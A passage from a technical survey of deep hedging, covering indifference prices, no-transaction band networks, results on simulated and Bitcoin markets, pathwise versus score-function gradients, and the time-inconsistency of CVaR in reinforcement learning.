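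For convex risk measures that are not OCEs, Buehler and colleagues propose a second neural network that represents the worst-case probabilities. The hedging network maximises the score while the second network minimises it. This is a harder problem than optimising an OCE, which adds only a single number to the parameters.

### The indifference price

The trained policy also gives the bank a price. Let V(Z) be the highest OCE that any policy can reach after selling the derivative, before the premium, and let V(0) be the highest OCE without the sale. The indifference price is the premium that makes the two situations equally good. By cash invariance, a premium p raises the score by exactly p, so

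p(Z) = V(0) − V(Z)

Buehler and colleagues write this price as p(Z) = π(−Z) − π(0), where π = −V is the least capital that a position needs under the best policy. If a bank could reach a score of 0.5 by trading stock alone and −1.5 after selling the option, it should charge 2.0. The formula subtracts π(0) so that a bank that already expects to profit from trading does not give up that profit by selling the option.

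When trading is free and some strategy reproduces the payout exactly, the indifference price equals the cost of that strategy for any utility function. With trading costs, the price depends on what else the bank holds. A new trade that offsets an existing risk should get a better price than one that adds to it, and the price of two options together may differ from the sum of their separate prices.

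Suppose prices have no trend. Trading alone has a mean profit of at most zero, and the OCE never exceeds the mean, so doing nothing is optimal and V(0) = 0. After selling the option, the mean is −E[Z] minus trading costs, so V(Z) ≤ −E[Z] and p(Z) ≥ E[Z]. An imperfect network achieves an OCE below V(Z), so in such a market it can only overstate the price, apart from sampling error. A lower price therefore indicates a better hedge, and several of the comparisons below rely on this.

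### A good network exists, but training may not find it

Buehler and colleagues prove that as the networks grow, the best score they can achieve approaches the best score of any policy. The proof assumes a finite, though possibly enormous, set of market scenarios. It uses Hornik's 1991 universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate essentially any function. The ideal holding on each date is a function of the information available by then, so some network comes arbitrarily close to it.

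The result shows that good weights exist, but not how large the network must be or whether gradient ascent will find them. The objective is concave in b, and in the holdings when trading costs are convex, but not in the network's weights. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that no general result guarantees a global optimum in reasonable time, and rely on the common belief that large networks usually reach a good enough optimum.

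The paper's version of Hornik's theorem requires each node to apply a bounded function, but the experiments use max(x, 0), which is unbounded. Other approximation theorems cover this function.

### Three experiments in simulated markets

All three experiments use daily trading over thirty trading days and evaluate the networks on paths not used in training. The simulated prices have no trend.

The first experiment has no trading costs and uses the Heston model, in which both the stock's price and its volatility change at random. The bank sells a call with a strike price of 100 on a stock that starts at 100. It can hedge with the stock and a variance swap, a contract whose value depends on the stock's variance. With continuous trading, these two instruments would reproduce the call's payoff exactly at a cost of 1.69. The benchmark is this complete-market hedge, adjusted once a day.

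Networks trained on CVaR at the 50% level produced almost the same distribution of hedging errors as the benchmark, and held similar amounts of stock across a grid of prices and variances. The indifference price at this level was 1.94, which included 0.25 to compensate the bank for the risk left by daily trading. At the 1% level, the price rose to 3.49. When Buehler and colleagues credited both networks with a premium of only 1.69, the 50% network's results were closer to zero on average, while the 1% network had smaller extreme losses.

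"Deep Hedging" also tests a call spread that pays nothing if the stock ends below 100, 1 if it ends above 101, and an amount that rises linearly in between. Near expiry, a small price move within that range can change the payout a lot, so the complete-market hedge changes quickly with the price. Networks trained with greater risk aversion changed their holdings more gradually, as if the payout began to rise at a lower price. Traders make a similar adjustment by hand, known as a barrier shift.

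This experiment shows that training can recover a hedge that was already close to optimal. Buehler and colleagues state in their abstract that the method outperforms the complete-market hedge when trading is costly, but they don't report that comparison in any of the three experiments. They did find that the networks needed the previous position as an input when trading costs were 1%, whereas leaving it out made little difference without costs.

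The second experiment measures how trading costs affect the indifference price under the entropic measure with λ = 1. In theory, small proportional costs ε raise the price by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), so costs eight times as high should raise it by four times as much. Buehler and colleagues trained networks at five cost levels, each half the previous one. Prices followed this rule closely in the Black–Scholes model, where it was already known to hold. The fitted exponent was also very close to 2/3 in the Heston model with two hedging instruments, for which there was no earlier theoretical or numerical result.

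The third experiment tests whether the method scales to more instruments. The bank sells calls on five independent Heston stocks and hedges with ten instruments. The objective is the expected squared hedging error at a fixed premium, which is not an OCE. Since the stocks are independent, the best possible error is at most five times the best error for one stock. After 200,000 training steps, the error was 0.20 for one stock and 1.13 for five, about 13% more than five times the single-stock error. On a laptop, training took 2.1 hours for one stock and 5.75 hours for five. Buehler and colleagues call this "far from a systematic study", and independent stocks are an easy case because the bank can hedge each one separately.

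### Building a no-transaction band into the network

With proportional trading costs, a hedger should tolerate small deviations from the ideal position, because the price may soon move back and the money spent on trading would be wasted. The best policy is often a no-transaction band, where the hedger trades only when the holding is outside a certain range, and then just enough to reach the nearest edge.

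An ordinary network has to discover this rule from its inputs, which include its own previous position. Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021), in *No-Transaction Band Network*, build the rule in. Their network observes only the market and outputs the two edges of the band. A fixed function then computes the new holding:

- if the old holding is below the lower edge, buy up to the lower edge;
- if it is above the upper edge, sell down to the upper edge;
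- otherwise, keep it.

They prove that a band of this kind is optimal for any twice-differentiable utility if the payout is smooth enough, trading costs are proportional and small, and the time between trades is short. Earlier proofs assumed exponential utility and covered European options, whose payout depends on the price on the final date.

In their experiments the entropic measure has λ = 1, the stock starts at 1 with annual volatility of 20%, and the option lasts thirty days. They compare the band network with a standard network of the same size and with a formula that Whalley and Wilmott derived in 1997 for small costs:

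half-width of the band = (3cSΓ²/(2λ))^(1/3)

Here c is the cost rate, S is the stock price and Γ is the rate at which the Black–Scholes hedge changes with S. The band is centred on delta, the number of shares held in the Black–Scholes hedge. The table gives the resulting indifference prices for a European call, as percentages of the initial stock price.

| Trading cost | Band network | Standard network | Whalley–Wilmott formula |
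|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.210 | 2.210 | 2.210 |
| 0.012% | 2.223 | 2.226 | 2.224 |
| 0.091% | 2.257 | 2.269 | 2.274 |
| 0.150% | 2.268 | 2.289 | 2.302 |
| 0.674% | 2.268 | 2.387 | 2.486 |

At a trading cost of 0.091%, the band network cuts the extra charge for trading costs by about a fifth relative to the standard network. It also trains faster, converging in fewer than 100 rounds of 50,000 simulated paths each, whereas the standard network had not converged after 1,000 rounds.

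Much of the band network's advantage at high costs, including the large gap in the last row, arises because the standard network kept trading when it should have stopped. With a stock price of 1, λ = 1 represents very little risk aversion, a hundred times less relative to the stock price than in the second experiment of Buehler and colleagues. Leaving the option unhedged therefore raises the price only from 2.210 to 2.268. Once costs reach about 0.15%, hedging is no longer worthwhile, and the band network stops trading.

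Imaki and colleagues found similar advantages for a lookback option, whose payout depends on the highest price reached, but the results varied far more between training runs at the highest transaction cost. Their design covers only one hedging instrument, and they expect extending it to several to be difficult. The original networks already handle ten instruments.

Another weakness is that the hard edges of the band block part of the gradient. When the old holding is outside the band, a small change in it has no effect on the new one, so no gradient passes back through it to earlier trades. Arzel and Lehdili replace the edges with a smooth function and start training from the Whalley–Wilmott width, so that the network learns only a correction. Their version reached a lower training loss in fewer steps than either the earlier band design or a standard network.

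Arzel and Lehdili also compare their networks with dynamic programming, which works backwards through a grid of prices and holdings. At a trading cost of 5%, the networks' prices for a one-year call lie between 0.0888 and 0.0900, while dynamic programming gives 0.1175. They do not determine why. But a seller who never trades would need only about 0.0892, calculated directly from the distribution of the final price. The optimal price cannot be higher than that, so the dynamic programming result must be too high. The networks' prices are all close to this no-trading price, and they differ from one another by no more than the sampling error expected from 10,000 test paths.

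Zhao and Cai (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Deep Hedging via Linearized Objective Neural Network*, argue that a rigid band may adapt poorly when markets change quickly. They change the training procedure instead, holding the gradient fixed for several updates at a time, and report faster and more stable convergence on simulated and real data.

### Use in banks and recent research

JP Morgan adopted a version of deep hedging to price a large part of its Euro Stoxx index options and a growing share of its S&P 500 options, according to the Risk.net podcast *Hans Buehler on the data science behind deep hedging*.

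*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) and *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) still train the cash variable b together with the network, combining b and the network's weights into one list of parameters. This turns deep hedging into an ordinary problem of minimising an expected loss, so existing methods for making such problems robust to a wrong market model apply to it.

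Some researchers change the objective. In *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026), the networks minimise the CVaR of a loss that excludes trading costs, plus separate penalties for costs, turnover and the number of trades. This gives the user direct control over how often the policy trades. But a penalty on average cost gives a dollar of cost the same weight in good and bad scenarios, whereas the original objective gives it more weight when the bank is losing money.

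Deep hedging is also used to test artificial market data. *Nonparametric Schrödinger Bridge Time Series Generator* (2026) trained hedging networks on generated price paths and evaluated them on 10,000 fresh paths from the true model. Training on data from one of its two generators gave nearly the same hedging results as training on true data.

Tests on real prices are less common. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) replaces part of the neural network with kernel methods, an older family of techniques for fitting functions. The method was competitive with standard deep hedging on real data, but the test had fewer than 834 samples, which is a small number for comparing tail losses.

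Kumar (2026) obtained the least favourable result in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, using Bitcoin options from the exchange Deribit. Each episode covers one option on one day, with hourly trading and a cost of 0.025% per trade. Kumar trained three networks on CVaR at the 5% level, two of them with an added penalty on turnover. One was a feed-forward network, which saw only the last four hours of market data. The other two were LSTMs, which carry information forward from earlier steps. The table shows the results in dollars for 11,546 test episodes.

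| Strategy | Mean profit | CVaR at 5% | Trading cost | Trades per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whalley–Wilmott band | −30.16 | −864 | 7.91 | 2.5 |
| Black–Scholes delta | −38.82 | −885 | 9.70 | 20.4 |
| LSTM | −47.34 | −966 | 9.97 | 20.4 |
| LSTM with turnover penalty | −47.24 | −977 | 9.43 | 20.4 |
| Feed-forward with larger penalty | −50.90 | −995 | 9.63 | 20.4 |

The networks did worse than both classical hedges even on CVaR, the measure they were trained on. The test episodes come from only 16 days, during a strong rise in the Bitcoin price. The gap in mean profit between the band and the two penalised networks is still statistically significant. The band's advantage over the Black–Scholes hedge is not statistically significant, and it disappeared in a calmer period.

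Kumar attributes the failure to too little data and to the lack of a built-in rule for when not to trade. The 8,922 training episodes come from 37 days, so they contain only 37 different Bitcoin price paths. The networks also did not receive the previous position as an input, which Buehler and colleagues had found necessary under trading costs. An LSTM could in principle reconstruct the previous position from earlier market data, but the feed-forward network could not, so it had no way to learn a no-transaction band. Kumar's results are therefore stronger evidence against training simplified networks on a few weeks of prices than against the original method.

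## When does the policy gradient require differentiating through the environment?

The gradient of an OCE has two formulas, and only one contains derivatives of the environment. Deep hedging uses that one when it trains a network by backpropagating through the formula for the bank's profit and loss. The other formula lets an OCE serve as the objective when the environment returns numbers without derivatives, as a video game, an exchange or a vendor's pricing software does. It also covers trading rules that have no useful derivative, such as a fixed fee per order.

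### Two formulas for one gradient

Let R be the return of a policy with weights θ. As in deep hedging, training maximises

J(θ, b) = b + E[u(R − b)]

The derivative with respect to b is 1 − E[u′(R − b)]. A program can estimate it from the returns alone, so only the derivative with respect to θ might require differentiating through the environment.

For the pathwise gradient, suppose the program draws all the random numbers for an episode in advance. With those numbers fixed, R is an ordinary function of θ, and the chain rule gives

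∂J/∂θ = E[ u′(R − b) · dR/dθ ]

Finding dR/dθ means following a small change in θ through the whole episode. Let the action be a_t = π_θ(s_t), the next state s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t) and the reward r(s_t, a_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t stands for the random numbers of step t. Then

- da_t/dθ = ∂π/∂θ + ∂π/∂s · ds_t/dθ
- ds_{t+1}/dθ = ∂f/∂s · ds_t/dθ + ∂f/∂a · da_t/dθ
- dR/dθ = Σ_t ( ∂r/∂s · ds_t/dθ + ∂r/∂a · da_t/dθ )

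The program needs the derivatives of f and r, which are part of the environment. The formula also assumes that R does not jump as θ changes, because with jumps the average of the derivatives no longer equals the derivative of the average. Kinks are allowed, such as the one in a proportional trading cost at a trade of zero.

The score-function gradient requires a random policy. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, π_θ(a | s), and the program draws each action from it. An episode then has probability

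p(s_0) · π_θ(a_0 | s_0) · p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · π_θ(a_1 | s_1) · …

where p describes the environment. Changing θ changes how likely each episode is, but not the return of any given episode. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out:

∂J/∂θ = E[ u(R − b) · Σ_t ∂ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)/∂θ ]

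Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 uses this formula with the return in place of u(R − b). Actions become more likely when they occur in episodes with high utility. The formula differentiates only the policy network, so the environment can be anything the program can run.

### Why b can stay fixed

The best b depends on the policy, so a change in θ also changes b. Neither formula has a term for this, and the envelope theorem explains why. If b*(θ) is the best b for each θ, the total derivative of the OCE is

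∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂b · db*/dθ

At the best b, ∂J/∂b is zero, and the second term disappears.

This proof assumes that b* changes smoothly. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) gives an argument for CVaR and the entropic measure that doesn't need this assumption. With b fixed at its best value for the current policy, J equals the OCE for that policy and is at most the OCE for any other policy, since a different b may be better there. The gap between J and the OCE is therefore smallest at the current policy, so their gradients are equal there if both are differentiable. The argument also shows that a new policy that raises J by some amount with b fixed raises the OCE by at least as much.

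When b is fixed, the problem is to maximise the expected value of a single reward, u(R − b), at the end of the episode. Methods for ordinary expected reward therefore apply, and Wang and colleagues use this reduction to build policy-gradient algorithms with convergence guarantees.

For CVaR, u′ jumps from 1/α to 0 at b. Wu and Jaimungal (2023), in *Robust Risk-Aware Option Hedging*, warn that naive backpropagation is inaccurate for such measures. They replace the derivative on each path with a weighted average over paths that ended with similar returns. Apart from this smoothing, their formula has the same expected value as the pathwise one when R has a continuous distribution, because R then equals b with probability zero. The warning matters more when many paths end with the same return, as when a bank leaves an option unhedged and it expires worthless.

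### A bet with one decision

Suppose a trader takes a position a in a bet that pays X per unit, where X is 2 or −1 with equal probability. The return is R = aX. With the exponential utility at λ = 1, the score is

OCE(aX) = −log( ½e^(−2a) + ½e^a )

The derivative is zero when e^(3a) = 2, so the best position is a = ln(2)/3, about 0.231. It scores 0.0566 and has a mean return of 0.1155. A trader who maximised the mean would want an unlimited position.

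In the pathwise gradient, dR/da is X and the weight u′(R − b) is e^(b − aX). At a = 0.5, the best b is about −0.008. An outcome of 2 contributes 0.73 and an outcome of −1 contributes −1.64. The gradient is their average, −0.45, so the trader should reduce the position. At a = 0.231, the contributions are 4/3 and −4/3, so the gradient is zero.

For the score-function gradient, the trader draws the position from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, so a = m + σε, where ε is a standard normal number. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to m is ε/σ, and each sample contributes

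u(aX − b) · ε/σ

This expression contains no derivative of aX, but the random position changes the problem. Averaging over ε turns e^(−aX) into e^(−mX + σ²X²/2), which changes the best mean position to ln(2)/3 + σ²/2 and lowers the best score by exactly σ². When σ is about 0.24, this reduction cancels the whole value of the bet.

The table gives the variance of a one-sample estimate at the best mean position.

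| Gradient | Best mean position | Best score | Variance | Variance with same-path baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0.231 | 0.0566 | 1.8 | – |
| Score-function, σ = 0.01 | 0.231 | 0.0565 | 1,116 | 5.3 |
| Score-function, σ = 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.0466 | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| Score-function, σ = 0.2 | 0.251 | 0.0166 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Less noise brings the score closer to the optimum but makes the gradient estimate far less precise. At σ = 0.01, the score-function method needs more than 600 times as many samples as the pathwise method for the same precision, because the outcome of the bet affects the utility much more than a tiny change in position does.

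The last column uses a remedy from Cherrat and colleagues. The program also evaluates the mean position m on the same X and subtracts the resulting utility from u(aX − b). This removes most of the noise from X and, because ε is independent of X, leaves the average gradient unchanged. In hedging, it requires a simulator that can replay a price path under a second policy, which is not possible in live trading.

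*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the two kinds of gradient on a two-dimensional test function and reports that updates varied much less with pathwise gradients, even when those gradients came from an inaccurate model of the objective. The lower variance does not remove the bias that a wrong model introduces.

### Random actions cannot improve on the best policy

The lower scores in the table are an instance of a general result. Suppose a decision maker uses policy i with probability p_i, and let R_i be the return of that policy. For any b, the mixture has the value

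b + Σ p_i E[u(R_i − b)] = Σ p_i { b + E[u(R_i − b)] } ≤ Σ p_i OCE(R_i)

The inequality holds for every b, including the best one, so the OCE of the mixture is at most the average of the separate OCEs. That is, the OCE is convex in the distribution of the return. The OCE of the mixture therefore cannot exceed the highest of the separate OCEs.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an OCE rewards diversification, because holding half of each position differs from tossing a coin to choose one. The bet above scores −0.355 with a position of 1. Holding half a unit in each of two independent bets of this kind scores about −0.017. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets gives the same distribution as a single bet, so it also scores −0.355.

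The result also covers fresh noise at every step, because the program could draw all the noise before the episode starts. Each draw then defines a deterministic policy whose actions depend on the time and the state. A bank therefore has no reason to keep random actions when it trades, although they are useful for estimating a gradient. Cherrat and colleagues evaluate their trained policies without the noise.

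### Why hedging is a favourable case

In deep hedging, the return is the gain on the holdings, Σ δ_k (S_{k+1} − S_k), less the trading costs, Σ c_k(δ_k − δ_{k−1}), and the option's payout, Z. If the bank's trades do not move the prices S_k, then neither the prices nor Z depend on θ, and the derivative reduces to

dR/dθ = Σ_k dδ_k/dθ · [ S_{k+1} − S_k − c_k′(δ_k − δ_{k−1}) + c_{k+1}′(δ_{k+1} − δ_k) ]

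The bracket is the profit from holding one more share on date k. Suppose trading costs 1%, the price rises from 100 to 103, and the bank buys on both days. An extra share bought today gains 3 and costs 1 in fees, but the bank then buys one fewer share tomorrow and saves 1.03 in fees, so the profit is 3.03. If the bank sells tomorrow, it has one more share to sell and pays 1.03 more in fees, so the profit is 0.97. The payout Z affects training only through the weight u′(R − b).

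Prices enter this formula as numbers, so the program never differentiates the price model. In their Heston experiments, for example, Buehler and colleagues draw the variance directly from its probability distribution at each step. Those draws would be awkward to differentiate, but the program doesn't need to do so because the variance does not depend on the bank's trades. Recorded prices work equally well if the bank is small enough that we can assume its trades would not have changed them.

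An early decision affects later ones only through the bank's own position, which is an input to the next network. Other financial problems have longer chains of dependence. *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice* (2026) trains a network to choose an investor's consumption and savings before and after retirement. The cash on any date depends on every earlier decision, so the derivative for that date runs back through the whole path. Automatic differentiation can compute it because the program itself simulates the investor's finances.

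### Where the derivative is missing or useless

With market impact, prices are no longer independent of trades. Buehler and colleagues describe a model in which buying n shares multiplies the current price by 1 + ιn before the model draws the next price. The derivative of R then has extra terms for the effect of each trade on all later prices and on the option's payout. A program can still compute these terms if it has a formula for how trades change prices, but it can't compute them from recorded prices alone, which don't show how the market would have reacted to different trades.

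With a fixed fee, the pathwise gradient can lead training to the wrong position even when the program includes the fee's formula. If the one-step bet carries a fee of 0.1 for any position of 0.05 or more in either direction, then by cash invariance the score at 0.231 falls from 0.057 to −0.043. A position just under 0.05 avoids the fee and scores 0.022. But the fee is constant around 0.231, so its derivative there is zero, the pathwise gradient remains zero, and training stops at 0.231.

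The score-function gradient can move the trader away from a position of 0.231 if the noise is wide enough. With σ = 0.1, about 3% of the positions drawn around 0.231 are small enough to avoid the fee, and the gradient points towards smaller positions. With σ = 0.01, almost none are, and the trader stays at 0.231.

Trading in whole lots causes a similar problem. If the bank must trade in multiples of ten shares, a small change in the network's output usually leaves the trade unchanged and occasionally changes it by a full lot, so the derivative of the trade with respect to the output is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, rounds the trade in the simulation but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, so the result is no longer the gradient of the true objective.

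Cherrat and colleagues tested both estimators on hedging a thirty-day call option in simulated markets and compared the results with a near-optimal hedge from dynamic programming. With ten trading dates, fractional holdings and a proportional cost of 1%, the pathwise method came within 2% of this reference in all twelve combinations of market and risk measure. The score-function method, with the same-path baseline, was at most 3.3% below the reference in eleven combinations and 10% below in the twelfth, which had sudden price jumps and the highest risk aversion.

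Restricting trades to whole lots and charging fees reversed the ranking. The next table gives results for thirty trading dates, lots of a tenth of a share, a proportional cost of 0.2% and a fee of 0.05% of the initial stock price per trade. Scores are percentages of the initial stock price, and higher is better. The actor–critic method is a score-function method with a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of the rest of the episode.

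| Risk measure | Dynamic programming reference | Pathwise, straight-through | Score-function | Actor–critic | Black–Scholes delta, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 50% | −3.25 | −3.57 | −3.42 | −3.41 | −4.02 |
| CVaR at 10% | −3.83 | −4.13 | −4.07 | −4.00 | −4.68 |
| Entropic, λ = 25 | −2.77 | −3.09 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −3.62 |
| Entropic, λ = 50 | −2.89 | −3.18 | −2.98 | −2.99 | −3.67 |

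Both methods that avoid derivatives beat the pathwise one in every training run. The pathwise gradient, though wrong, still closed 58 to 66% of the gap between the rounded delta hedge and the reference. Each method had only three runs per setting, all on one simulated option, but the runs differed by no more than 0.05.

In other environments, the simulator may return only a result, as with a game engine or an external pricing program. This leaves the score-function gradient or a gradient-free search. Robotics researchers have addressed this by writing simulators that supply derivatives. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several, including Brax and a version of MuJoCo, and cites earlier work by Suh and colleagues on when they help. In that work, the benefit depended on how smooth the reward is and how strongly each step amplifies small changes in the state.

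Long horizons are difficult when the dynamics amplify small changes. If each step enlarges a change by 10%, a hundred steps enlarge it by a factor of almost 14,000, and the pathwise gradient becomes enormous on some paths. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) states that pathwise gradients have far lower variance when the dynamics are smooth and do not expand small differences over the horizon. Otherwise, a learned critic can replace the later part of the episode, so that the program differentiates through only a short stretch. Hedging with exogenous prices causes little amplification. Under a no-transaction band, for instance, a small change in yesterday's holding either carries over unchanged or disappears when the bank trades to the edge of the band.

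### Correct gradients and the wrong hedge

A correct derivative can still lead to a poor hedge if the objective has several peaks. In *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity*, Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues (2025) prove that if utility is increasing and concave and trading costs are convex, the objective has a single peak over all continuous deterministic policies. The value of a position also has a single peak as a function of the next holding. The theorem is about policies, so a particular network could still have local optima in its weights.

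The main experiments cap the trading cost, as a broker might for large orders. In one market, the stock starts at 5 and moves between nine possible prices. Trading costs 0.25 per share up to a maximum of 0.05, so shares beyond the first 0.2 add no cost. This drop in marginal cost creates two separate peaks in the objective, and the best first holding, 0.6 shares, is at one of them.

Maggiolo and colleagues trained deep hedging 100 times on the squared hedging error, and it found the right peak in about 26% of the runs, roughly as often as the random initial weights already favoured that peak. They compared it with AlphaZero, the system known for chess and Go, which uses neural networks to guide a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero found the right peak in every run. In a second market with many more possible prices, the success rates were 13% for deep hedging and 97% for AlphaZero.

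The capped cost has kinks but no jumps, so the pathwise gradient was valid in these markets. Deep hedging failed because it improves a policy by small steps, and a score-function method with little noise could fail in the same way. AlphaZero avoids this failure by comparing distant actions directly. Maggiolo and colleagues did not test other reinforcement learning methods, and they concede that AlphaZero's complexity limits its use with many assets, where deep hedging remains more practical.

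### Hedging with PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used score-function method. It uses a critic to reduce variance and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) use PPO to hedge a call option with the stock and a second, longer-dated option, which protects against changes in volatility but is more expensive to trade.

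They train the network on simulated Heston prices and give it only quantities a trader can observe. In simulation, PPO matched the standard two-instrument hedge at the baseline trading cost and increasingly outperformed it as costs rose. Part of this advantage is expected, because the standard hedge does not account for costs. On S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022, PPO had lower profit-and-loss volatility than the standard hedge at similar trading costs, and the difference arose mostly in periods of high volatility.

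The objective sums daily rewards instead of applying an OCE to the total return. Each day's reward is the profit minus λ times its square. The profit includes the change in the option's market price, so a good hedge is not penalised for losses on the shares that the option offsets. The sum of these rewards approximates mean minus variance when daily profits are uncorrelated and small on average.

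Colombi and colleagues assume proportional costs and prices that do not react to trades, so they could have used a pathwise gradient. They chose PPO because it had ranked first in one earlier comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms for hedging and second in another. Their results show that a method can produce a good hedge on real prices without differentiating through the environment, but comparing it with classical hedges does not show whether backpropagation would have done better.

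### How many paths a risk-averse gradient uses

Risk aversion adds noise to both the score-function and pathwise gradient estimators. Under CVaR, u(R − b) is zero on paths that end above b, so those paths contribute nothing to either gradient. With the same-path baseline, a path contributes if either the random hedge or the mean hedge ends below b, but Cherrat and colleagues still conclude that the batch must grow in proportion to 1/α.

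They also put a number on the loss for the pathwise gradient. Let ω = u′(R − b) be the weight of a path at the best b, so that E[ω] = 1. If the average squared size of dR/dθ is at most κ² at every level of return, the variance of the gradient from B paths is at most

κ² · E[ω²] / B

An unweighted average over B/E[ω²] paths has the same bound, and this number is the effective sample size. In the one-step bet at its optimum, the weights are 2/3 and 4/3, so E[ω²] is 10/9 and a thousand samples are worth 900. For CVaR, ω is 1/α with probability α and zero otherwise, which gives

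E[ω²] = α · (1/α)² = 1/α

A batch of 4,096 paths is then equivalent to 2,048 paths at the 50% level, about 410 at 10% and 41 at 1%. By this measure, moving from the 20% level to the 1% level requires 20 times as many paths. Gupte and colleagues' worst-case bound for estimating the OCE itself implied 400 times as many, because it depends on the square of the largest weight, however rarely that weight occurs.

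For the entropic measure, E[ω²] depends on the policy, and it equals exp(λ²s²) if returns are normal with standard deviation s. Cherrat and colleagues set λ to one over the standard deviation of a delta hedge's return and calculated E[ω²] for three fixed policies. It was 4.5 for the delta hedge, about 26,000 for half of that hedge and about 440,000 for no hedge. A network that starts far from a reasonable hedge may therefore learn from only a few extreme paths in each batch. Starting with a smaller λ would reduce this problem.

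Across ten risk measures, the rank correlations between these factors and the measured variance of the gradient were 0.95 to 0.98. As a remedy, the theory suggests simulating bad scenarios more often and reducing their weights to compensate. When prices are exogenous, this correction does not involve the policy. Cherrat and colleagues made jumps five times as frequent during training in the market with sudden jumps. The score-function method's gap to the reference fell from 10% to 1.9%, and the pathwise method's from 1.1% to 0.1%.

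### Is deep hedging reinforcement learning?

Some of Frédéric Godin's colleagues deny that deep hedging is reinforcement learning, partly because of how it computes its gradient. One objection is that feedback arrives only at the end of each path. Another is that the method lacks the usual features of reinforcement learning: a value function, a Bellman equation linking the value of one state to the next, step-by-step updates and deliberate exploration. On this view, deep hedging is a neural-network method for stochastic optimal control.

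Godin (2026), in *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, accepts the description of the method but rejects the conclusion that it is not reinforcement learning. He relies on the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which defines reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent learning to achieve a goal through interaction, and treats value functions as one tool among several. REINFORCE also updates only after the episode ends and has no value function, yet researchers have always counted it as reinforcement learning. Deep hedging differs from REINFORCE because it uses the pathwise estimator instead of the score function. A nonlinear risk measure changes only how the program combines the derivatives from different paths.

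Godin argues that an agent needs to explore only when it does not know the effects of its actions. In deep hedging, the derivative already gives what a slightly different holding would have earned on the same price path. This argument is convincing for fractional holdings, proportional costs and exogenous prices, but weaker for whole lots and fixed fees, where the derivative gives the wrong effect for a trade. In those cases, random trial trades led to better hedges in the experiments of Cherrat and colleagues.

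## What must an optimal policy remember?

Under most OCEs, the best action depends on both the current state and the rewards already collected. Maximising expected reward never requires tracking those rewards. Wang and colleagues show the difference with a two-state environment.

In the first state, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The episode then ends. The objective is CVaR at the 25% level.

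| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | Returns and their probabilities | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Sure 0.5 | Sure 0.5 | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Sure 0.5 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |
| Sure 0.5 | Gamble | 0.5 (1/2), 1 (1/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |

A policy without memory must act the same way after either reward, so it scores at most 0.5. Choosing at random does not help, because the OCE of a mixture of policies never exceeds the best of their separate OCEs. A policy that reacts to the first reward can score 0.75 by taking the sure amount after a reward of 1 and the gamble after a reward of 0. The sure amount guarantees a total of 1.5 in the first case but only 0.5 in the second, where the gamble brings the total to 1.5 three times out of four.

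### Why the Bellman equation fails

Many reinforcement learning methods work backwards from the end of the episode. If V(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + V(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. A program can find the best action in every late state first and then use the resulting values to choose earlier actions. This relies on the tower property, by which the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. Raising the conditional average in any state therefore raises the total.

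The same procedure gives a suboptimal policy for CVaR. In the second state, the gamble fails with probability 25%, so its CVaR at 25% is 0, while the sure amount has a CVaR of 0.5. A program working backwards would therefore always choose the sure amount and end up with a CVaR of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

The property that CVaR lacks is time consistency. Let C_t(X) be the score of the return X given everything the decision maker knows at step t. The scores are time-consistent if, whenever X scores at least as high as Y at step t + 1 in every scenario, X also scores at least as high as Y at step t. As Cherrat and colleagues note, for measures that are cash-invariant and monotone this is equivalent to

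C_t(X) = C_t(C_{t+1}(X))

In the example, let X be the return of the policy that reacts and Y the return of the policy that always takes the sure amount. After a first reward of 0, X scores 0 and Y scores 0.5. After a first reward of 1, both score 1.5. Y scores at least as high as X in both cases, but before the first reward, X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.5.

This failure affects a popular method in distributional reinforcement learning. A program learns the whole distribution of the remaining rewards and, in each state, takes the action with the best risk score. In this environment, the program would take the sure amount both times. Wang and colleagues add that the method can fail to converge in some environments. According to Cherrat and colleagues, the resulting policy does not maximise the risk measure of the total reward or, in general, any other stated objective.

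### Which measures are time-consistent?

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that very few risk measures are time-consistent. They consider scores that are cash-invariant and monotone and give a sure payment of zero a score of zero. They also require law invariance, meaning that the score depends only on the probability distribution of X, and relevance, meaning that a position with some chance of a loss and no chance of a gain scores below zero. Under these conditions, the scores are time-consistent if and only if

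C_t(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX) | information at step t]

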